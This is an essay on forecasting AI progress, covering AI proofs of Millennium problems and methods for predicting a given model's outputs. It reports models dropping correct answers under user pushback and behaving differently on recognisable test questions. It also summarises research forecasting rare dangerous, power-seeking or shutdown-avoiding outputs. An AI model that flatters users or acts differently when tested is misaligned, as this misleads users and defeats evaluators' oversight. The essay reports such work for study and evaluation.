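In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers of 277 experts as 10 per cent by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by the end of 2030 and 60 per cent by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar figures, but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50 per cent or more and another quarter said 10 per cent or less.

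Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. These experts also pointed to AI's olympiad medals and argued that mathematics suits AI because its results can be checked.

Experts with low forecasts replied that olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They added that only one Millennium problem had been solved in 25 years, a slow rate to extrapolate from. Many thought that the remaining problems needed new concepts, and that language models would need an entirely different architecture to invent them. One expert argued that reinforcement learning needs problems whose solutions a program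 can grade, and that developers may struggle to create such problems beyond the level of human experts.

Hassabis's deadline passed in July 2026, and OpenAI produced a solution to Navier–Stokes that September. Experts who trusted his statement were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about the company.

The survey's rules make the 10 per cent figure hard to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts the answer as "Yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. Under the institute's own rules, it considers a prize only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians have generally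 accepted it, and at least two years have passed.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the survey, explains his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040, but only 2 per cent for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025 to meet the two-year rule. An expert who thought AI had a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem by the end of 2027, and the institute a 20 per cent chance of reporting it in time, would have answered 10 per cent. An expert who ignored the rules and doubted that AI could do it would have given the same answer. The official answer for 2027 may well be "No" even though AI has solved two of the problems, and both experts would then get an excellent score.

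The 2030 figure is a fairer test. If the institute waits two years before accepting a solution, one had to appear by the end of 2028 to count, so the median expert gave about a 20 per cent chance to an AI solution within three and a half years. The first AI solution appeared after one year. If the institute accepts it by the end of 2030, a forecast of 20 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's forecast of 40 per cent will have a score of 0.36.

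Forecasters on Metaculus were less sceptical. They gave 58 per cent to *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* and 40 per cent to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. Multiplying the two, which assumes that AI's share doesn't depend on the date, gives AI about a 23 per cent chance of solving one before 2028. That is more than twice the LEAP figure, although LEAP also counted cases in which AI only helped. Some of the gap may come from the two-year rule.

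### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids such as water and air. They treat a fluid as continuous, ignoring its molecules. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against this by evening out differences in speed. Since no real fluid can move infinitely fast, a blow-up would show where the equations stop describing real fluids.

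Expert opinion on the answer changed within a decade. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity [blow-up]," the mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blow-up in a simpler case, a fluid without viscosity in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. In September 2026 OpenAI's system proved that a fluid with viscosity can blow up too, so a forecast based on the 2016 consensus would have been wrong.

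The answer also depends on how the question is worded. In OpenAI's proof, the fluid blows up while a smooth outside force pushes it, which the official problem allows. But the official statements that fluids always stay smooth concern fluids with no outside force. Those statements could still be true, so the proof did not refute a forecaster who had said that fluids stay smooth without a force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

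According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI asked some groups of AI agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that fluids can blow up. A company that does this can expect an answer without predicting which one it will be.

The date of the Navier-Stokes proof surprised even the people running the system that found it. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that a rival had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The model's agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

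During those 88 hours, however, OpenAI's staff made a good forecast. Nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, which was better evidence than anything the experts had in 2025. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems and moved agents to it from the others until about 10,000 were working together.

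Few people had pursued the method that worked. Since 2013 most researchers had simulated a near blow-up on a computer and tried to prove that the simulation's errors were too small to matter. Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa used no computers. They added together infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, so that the sum blew up. The force they needed was too irregular for the prize, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, OpenAI's proof used the same broad approach as Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on closely related problems with AI models. Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" was pursuing that approach.

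In June, Howlett (2026) had reported in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* that new results challenged AI's promise on these equations and suggested "a more human path forward". People did devise the approach that succeeded, but AI took the last step. How independently it did so is disputed. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his working sessions with the company's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw his work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from those sessions helped improve its models.

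### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below any number x. For a million, it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x. If it is true, the error for a million must be below about 550. Riemann stated it in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero.

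Most mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* put the probability at 92 per cent, if a proof came by 2100. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros of the Riemann zeta function and found every one where Riemann expected it.

That was good evidence but not knowledge, because patterns in the primes can hold for a very long time and then fail. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes up to x for every x at which anyone has compared the two. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates the number for some larger x.

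On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Forecasters who had the right answer had been far off on the date. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that forecasters had still put a proof at 2035 one week earlier. Zvi, who quotes him, traces the figure to Metaculus. An earlier version of the Metaculus forecast appears beside casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, and Zvi also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao:

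| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Metaculus | April 2044, with a range from June 2030 to February 2075 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | The 2040s |
| Mid-October 2026 | Terence Tao | "maybe 2050" |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

Zvi points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd's real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that superforecasters more recently gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

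Claude did worse than the crowd. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it gave 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. If a proof is equally likely to arrive at any time, a median date in the middle of 2035 implies a chance of about 8 per cent a year, or 0.9 per cent in 40 days, nearly 20 times Claude's figure. Claude later identified its biggest mistake as failing to treat the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof in the next 40 days if they have heard that one exists.

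A few people did get the date right. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that a proof would come by the end of 2026, and he won $200. On 20 July 2026 a writer who posts as "Myk is Walking Backwards" published a story in which the hypothesis is settled on 21 November 2026, the day independent checkers certified the proof. In the same story, somebody overturns Gödel's theorem the following February. With so many people guessing, a few will get the date right by luck, so neither case is strong evidence of foresight.

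Forecasters did much better on whether AI would be involved. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a small play-money market, stood in February 2026 at 1.7 per cent for people alone, 3 per cent for AI alone, 20 per cent for people and AI together, and 75 per cent for no proof. The traders therefore thought that if there was a proof, AI was about 93 per cent likely to have a part in it. They were right that people and AI would find it together, although they had thought a proof by 2028 unlikely.

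People working without AI may not have been far behind. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without it, though he says the draft has problems.

Tao was partly right about the method. He had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. So the proof did need a new idea of roughly the kind Tao described, but he was wrong to infer that current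 AI could not help find one.

Any account of the method is provisional. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and he warns that his own description of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt, who lost the bet to Schwartz, says that no human understands the proof yet.

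### Multiplying whole numbers

Experts were wrong about how fast multiplication can be. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that no method can multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. After Harvey and van der Hoeven found a method that matched this number in 2019, most researchers on the problem thought it was the limit. OpenAI's method of October 2026 takes very slightly fewer steps, though only for numbers so large that the gain has no practical use.

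In 2025, experts believed in both the multiplication limit and the Riemann hypothesis, but the evidence for the two was quite different. Trillions of calculations could have refuted the Riemann hypothesis and didn't, and mathematicians had proved versions of it in simpler settings. The main evidence for the multiplication limit was that able people had looked for a faster method and failed. Nobody had proved that multiplication needs more than about n steps. If a belief depends mostly on failed searches, people should hold it less firmly once a much better searcher arrives.

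People who mistakenly believed that no faster method existed had no reason to predict when one would be found, who would find it, how it would work or what part a machine would play. With the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, people believed the right answer, but that didn't help them guess when a machine would prove it.

### The problems that AI left unsolved

OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems before the October release, mostly with a single prompt for each. Zvi reports that it published 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three that lacked Lean proofs. The model produced something that OpenAI published for about 9 per cent of the problems if each family counts as one problem solved, or about 18 per cent if each manuscript does. The release included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to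 one ranking.

These failures are weaker evidence about future models than one might expect. In September, OpenAI's agents failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six problems they attempted. In October the company's model proved a weaker version, which bounds the error in the count of primes less tightly. Six weeks later Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported in August that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week before. That may well have been true, even though the proof came three months later.

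Forecasts that pooled many problems were also too low. In December 2025, traders in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave AI a 13 per cent chance of solving at least one conjecture on the list before 2027. This is equivalent to giving each conjecture an independent chance of about 0.1 per cent. But a model good enough to settle one famous conjecture was good enough to settle many, so underestimating how quickly models would improve made all of those chances too low.

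### P versus NP

P versus NP, another of the Millennium problems, was still open at the beginning of December 2026. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Suppose someone has a list of 100 whole numbers, each 30 digits long, and wants to know whether some of them add up to a particular 31-digit total. A computer can add up a proposed selection and check it almost instantly. But there are more than a million trillion trillion possible selections. Nobody knows a method that is always much faster than searching through an enormous number of them, though a fast method exists if P equals NP.

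Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, who both study the theory of computation, believe that P does not equal NP, so that no fast method exists, but they disagree about when this will be proved. After a week of AI results in their field, Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November 2026 that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off. Fortnow, in "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" (December 2026), stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

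Fortnow's reason is that he sees no good approach. Tao's similar doubt about Riemann was a poor guide to the date, but Fortnow's is better supported, because mathematicians have proved that some approaches cannot work. In 1975, for example, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer the answers to some fixed set of hard questions. They showed that P equals NP for some choices of questions but not for others. An argument that works equally well whichever questions are chosen therefore cannot settle the real problem. Alpöge had Stepanov's proof to imitate, and OpenAI's agents had the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but nobody has pointed to a comparable model for P versus NP.

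Aaronson can reply that AI has been finding approaches that experts didn't see. OpenAI's October release proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. The result does not settle P versus NP, but OpenAI also succeeded on a related problem before it succeeded with Navier–Stokes.

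Traders moved towards Aaronson's view. In the week of the Riemann proof, the price of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Zvi calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5 per cent was too low. A rise from 5 to 50 per cent moves the odds from 19 to 1 against to even. To justify that by the Riemann proof alone, a trader would have to think the proof 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be solved before 2028 as if it won't. That seems too high, because people already had months of other evidence about AI's mathematical ability, and the agents that tried the problem in September had failed.

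Neither expert's forecast can be scored as it stands, because "not far" gives no date and nobody knows how long Fortnow will live. Aaronson and Fortnow could instead each give a probability that, by 31 December 2030, the organisations behind Lean will have certified a proof that settles P versus NP either way. This wording would avoid the Clay Institute's two-year wait.

### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

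Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI model can make a discovery that people have already made. Developers would train the model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the proposal in October 2026. Hassabis intends it as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

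The main advantage of this test is that the examiners have the answer and the model doesn't. It also tests whether a model can come up with a new idea, which the 2026 proofs mostly leave open. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but a physicist in 1911 had no statement of general relativity to prove, so the model would have to arrive at the idea that matter curves space and time.

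The examiners could mark the result fairly precisely. In 1911 Einstein calculated, from an early version of his ideas, that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. The finished theory gives about 1.75, and astronomers first measured the effect in 1919. A model that produced the larger figure from its own equations would have gone beyond anything in its training text. Getting the orbit of Mercury right would be weaker evidence, because astronomers already knew in 1911 how far it departed from Newton's theory, so a model could adjust its equations to fit.

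A pass could still be misleading. Modern editions of old books have introductions and footnotes, and a few sentences in them about curved space would spoil the test. The prompt can also give too much away. Asking the model to reconcile gravity with Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity reveals which problem is worth solving, and in 1911 choosing that problem was part of the achievement. If the model wrote 10,000 theories and the examiners picked out the one they recognised, this would show that the model can generate the right theory, but not that it, or anyone in 1911, could have identified it.

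A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a current model, so the model might fail because it had too little training data rather than because it couldn't form new concepts. Developers could check this by first testing whether it can solve ordinary physics problems of the period.

Even a clean pass would do little to help predict when future discoveries will happen. Examiners can choose general relativity because they know that a person reached it from the evidence of 1911 in about four years. Nobody knows whether today's evidence is enough to reach the theory physicists are looking for now. Developers could repeat the test with other years and discoveries, including years followed by decades without a breakthrough, and count how often the model claimed one anyway.

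## Predicting what a particular model will say

People who use AI at work need to know what their current model will output for the next invoice or legal question. Unlike people who forecast future models, they can test the model they are asking about. Running a copy of it would give the exact output, but developers of commercial models rarely give out copies, so most people have to predict the output from other evidence.

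### Knowing the fact and predicting the answer

Volvo Buses made a bus called the B58, and BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, which company produces the Volvo B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. A person can know the right answer to such a question without being able to predict the model's answer, or the reverse, so there are four combinations:

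1. A person knows the fact and can predict the answer. Anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can be almost certain that a current chatbot will say so.
2. A person knows the fact but can't predict the answer. A bus enthusiast who knows who made the B58 would naturally expect Gemma to name Volvo, and would nearly always be wrong.
3. A person can predict the answer but doesn't know the fact. Someone who knows nothing about buses but has asked Gemma the question 50 times can predict "BMW" and be right about three times in four. They still wouldn't know whether BMW made the bus.
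4. A person neither knows the fact nor can predict the answer. Someone who has never seen the county survey asks a small offline model when the obscure bridge was built. They don't know the year, or which year the model will print.

Knowing a subject is a good way to predict a model's answers only if the model is usually right about that subject. Otherwise, seeing the model's earlier answers is more useful.

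### Why answers vary when knowledge does not

Gemma's parameters are the same every time someone asks about the B58, but its answer can change, partly by design. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each token with the probability the model assigns it, so Gemma sometimes names another company. At 0, the program always picks the most probable token, though tiny rounding differences between computers can still change which token that is when two are nearly tied.

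A model's answers can also depend on which company hosts it. *The Quine Test* (2026) used 110 choices between two short options, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline. When two companies hosted the same version of a model, its usual answers matched on only 92.5 per cent of the choices.

Wording has a larger effect on some questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model. One problem says that the square root of x + 2 is 2 and asks for (x + 2)², which is 16. It was easy for most other models. Qwen picked a wrong option on the original wording and the right one on all seven rewordings. On a harder problem about complex numbers, it was right on the original wording but got only two of the seven rewordings right. Someone who tried only the original wordings would have misjudged Qwen on both problems.

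*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented the same multiple-choice questions to models in eight ways. Every model changed its choice more often on hard questions than on easy ones. AutoTrust-JEV-27B changed 18 per cent of its initially correct answers to easy questions in at least one of the other presentations, and 45 per cent of its initially correct answers to hard questions. A correct answer to a hard question is therefore weaker evidence of what the model will answer next time than a correct answer to an easy one.

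The model's context also includes the earlier conversation and any hidden instructions from the company that runs it. Asking "Are you sure?" can make a model drop a correct answer. Training may encourage this, because people who rank replies tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Training also affects when a model refuses to answer. Li, for example, found a jump in refusals between two versions of Claude. So a forecaster who knows exactly which facts a model has stored could still be wrong about most of its replies.

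### Facts that a model holds but does not state

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether models hold facts that they fail to express. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity as it processed a question and an answer. They tested the classifier on different questions from those used in training, so it couldn't have memorised the test answers.

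The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's own output probabilities did. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. On the B58 question, the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first, an answer that Gemma never gave in 1,000 tries.

For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Luck probably explains some of these cases, since a random ranking of one right answer and nine wrong ones puts the right one first a tenth of the time. It doesn't explain the overall gap, which was statistically significant for every model and every type of question.

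Asking the model repeatedly recovers little of this knowledge. Taking the model's most probable token at each step gave the right answer 21 per cent of the time, and letting the classifier choose among 1,000 answers raised this to 24 per cent. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the figure was 32 per cent. A forecast that Gemma won't name Volvo Buses is therefore safe for now, but a better way of picking tokens could make it wrong without adding any facts to the model. The method required too much computation to use on larger models, so these figures are weak evidence about how much knowledge current leading models contain but don't output.

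A model may behave differently in use than it did in testing. Testers tend to write short, clear questions, while users may paste in part of a contract and ask what it means. The company may have changed the hidden instructions or added a search tool since the test. Test questions are also often recognisable as tests, and if training rewarded certain behaviour on questions like these, the model may not behave that way elsewhere. Testing on real past requests removes some of these differences.

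### Human intuition

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task. When they picked the two questions at random, most people didn't revise their estimates. People were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one.

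People sometimes revised their predictions in reasonable but mistaken ways. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly identified which position a footballer ended up in after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would get a nearly identical question right, but it got that one wrong. In another case, the model answered a question about Hume's theory of morality but failed to identify which of two simple stories described something clearly wrong.

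Vafa and colleagues trained a program on the responses to estimate what people would expect of eight models, then compared these expectations with the models' real answers. GPT-4 had the best score for a user who relies on a model when it seems more likely right than wrong, but the worst, 0.379, for a cautious user who relies on it only when at least 99 per cent sure it is right. Vafa and colleagues conclude that strong models can give people false confidence. But the best score for the cautious user was 0.392, and the scores came from only 500 pairs of questions, so the ranking is not secure.

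The scores more strongly support a different conclusion, that seeing GPT-4's answer to one unrelated question did almost nothing to help people predict which other questions it would get right. If GPT-4 got three quarters of the questions right (an assumed figure), its two scores imply that people put its chance of being right at about 63 per cent on average, both for the questions it got right and for those it got wrong. Regular users have more evidence because they see many answers to similar questions.

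A more capable model can be less accurate in practice if users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user might trust the first with arithmetic alone and the second with all three. If the user asks each model equal numbers of every kind of question they trust it with, the first is always right and the second is right two thirds of the time.

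### Easy questions that current models miss

The models in that study are long out of date, but success on hard questions still doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

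The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86 per cent. One weaker model scored 19 per cent.

Much of the drop from about 97 to 86 per cent could come from requiring several right answers at once. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time gets four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time, and sixteen in a row 61 per cent of the time.

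A forecaster needs to know whether the errors are random. The five best models solved every family at least once, so they had the ability but used it unreliably. If the cause is random sampling, nobody can say which attempt will fail. But across all the models, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, which extra reasoning improved much less than it improved work on text. Someone using a current model can therefore expect more trouble with pictures than with simple text.

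The error rates overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because each family began with a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers also preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release. Google is asking the public for new everyday questions that models still get wrong, so later versions may be harder.

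### Training a second model to predict success

A program can find patterns in a model's errors that people miss. Zhou and colleagues call such a program an assessor. It learns from the model's successes and failures on past tasks, then estimates the chance of success on a new task before the model attempts it.

They illustrate the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so an assessor that knows the route and the weather can predict their failures well. Two others fail just as often but in no simple pattern, so passengers cannot easily tell which journeys to avoid.

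A company can use an assessor to restrict a model to tasks at which the model is likely to succeed. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. The assessor might pick out 600, of which the model gets 582 (97 per cent) right. The model gets 218 (about 55 per cent) of the other 400 right, and the company can give those 400 to its staff. A company with several models can send each question to the cheapest one that the assessor predicts will succeed.

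An assessor's accuracy means little without a baseline. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that sends each complaint to one of five departments at random, and they put its predictability at 20 per cent. They define predictability as how often the best predictor correctly says whether the program will succeed. By that definition the figure should be 80 per cent, because someone who always predicts failure is right four times in five without knowing which complaints will reach the right department.

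Assessors also need informative clues, such as how other models did on the same question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* found that different groups of models mostly agree on which problems are hard, though estimates of difficulty depend somewhat on which models are in the group. Results from much weaker models would probably be less useful, since the model being assessed may get nearly all of the same problems right.

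### Asking the model about itself

A model might be able to predict its own answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models about a property of the reply they would give to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt and checked each prediction against the actual reply.

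At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 33 to 49 per cent. To find out whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, they also trained other models on the same examples:

| Model whose answers were the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model's predictions |
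|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More training examples did not close the gap. When the researchers later trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 22 per cent, even though the new training included no predictions.

Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model can report facts about itself that its training data doesn't contain. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model's advantage could come from other differences between the two models. Researchers were still arguing about this in 2026, when *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* cited both "Emergent introspective awareness in large language models" and "Can LLMs introspect? A reality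 check".

A forecaster does not need to settle that dispute, because 49 per cent accuracy is too low to rely on, whatever produces it. For short answers like these, running the prompt is also simpler. Self-prediction would be more useful for long outputs, but even trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked how long a reply would be or what they would call a story's main character.

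A model also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A company that wants to know when its model will change its answer could therefore train a different model to predict it.

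These percentages probably don't apply to current models, which can write out their reasoning. A model allowed to do that could draft its reply and then describe the draft, which amounts to running the prompt. The most practical self-prediction is a model's estimate of whether it will get a question right. Binder and colleagues cite several studies in which models learned to make such estimates and could, to some extent, make them for new kinds of question. The estimates still need to be checked against the model's actual results.

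### Extrapolating to rare answers

A company may care less about a model's typical answers than about a dangerous one that appears once in a million requests. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find it. If 1,000 test prompts produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, which is 3 million dangerous answers in a billion requests. At that rate, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 1,000 prompts would produce none.

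Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce an unwanted output, which gives more information than recording only whether it did. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, even if the model never produces the sentence. For harmful instructions in general, they estimate it by running the prompt hundreds of times.

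They then look at the riskiest prompts. If p is the probability for the riskiest prompt in a set, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Chance that the riskiest prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
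| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Small risks also add up over many requests. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is above 99 per cent.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how likely a model was to provide it when given the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. It did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding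 shutdown, where its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average.

The forecasts assume that real requests resemble the test prompts. That is reasonable for ordinary customers, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The method also relies on the ten riskiest test prompts, so an unusual sample can distort the forecasts. The experiments used Claude 3.5 and older models, and extrapolated at most about a thousandfold. The mathematics isn't specific to those models, but a developer would have to check that the pattern holds for a new model before trusting the forecasts.

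Estimating a very small probability by running a model repeatedly takes many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering the model towards the harmful behaviour and then correcting the estimate for the steering. If the steered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 100,000 times less likely from the normal model, then the normal model's probability of a harmful answer is about 0.5 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 200,000. A few hundred runs of the steered model may be enough to estimate this, whereas a few hundred runs of the normal model would almost certainly produce no harmful answers.

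### Measuring predictability on one's own tasks

None of these results shows how predictable a model will be for a particular law firm or hospital. The firm can measure that itself:

1. Collect about 200 recent tasks, with their original wording and attachments, and decide in advance what counts as a right answer.
2. Use the same model version, hidden instructions, tools and temperature as in daily work.
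3. Before running anything, write down a probability that the model will get each task right. An assessor or the model itself can supply a second set of probabilities.
4. Run each task twice in separate conversations, then once more with different wording.
5. Mark the answers and calculate the average Brier score of the predictions on the first two runs.
6. Compare this with the score from giving every task the model's overall success rate, and with the best score anyone could get.

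The best possible Brier score is about half the share of tasks on which the two identical runs differ. If a task has a probability p of success, the lowest average score anyone can get on it is p(1 − p), which is half the chance that one run succeeds and the other fails, 2p(1 − p).

Suppose the model always succeeds on 160 of the 200 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 40. Its overall success rate is 90 per cent, so a forecast of 90 per cent for every task scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two runs should differ on about 20 tasks, or 10 per cent, so the best possible score is about half that rate, or 0.05. If the firm's lawyers score 0.06, they have achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over forecasting the overall rate. This fraction is rough because, with only 200 tasks, the rate of disagreement between runs could easily be 6 or 14 per cent instead of 10.

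A second model might have a 90 per cent chance of success on each of the 200 tasks. The two runs would then differ on about 18 per cent of them, and the best possible forecast would score 0.09, the same as a forecast based on the overall rate. No lawyer or assessor could tell in advance which answers would be wrong. The firm would do better running each task three times and taking the majority verdict, which would be right about 97 per cent of the time if errors on different runs are independent.

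If the reworded run disagrees with the other runs much more often than those runs disagree with each other, the model is sensitive to phrasing. Staff could then use a standard template for their requests.

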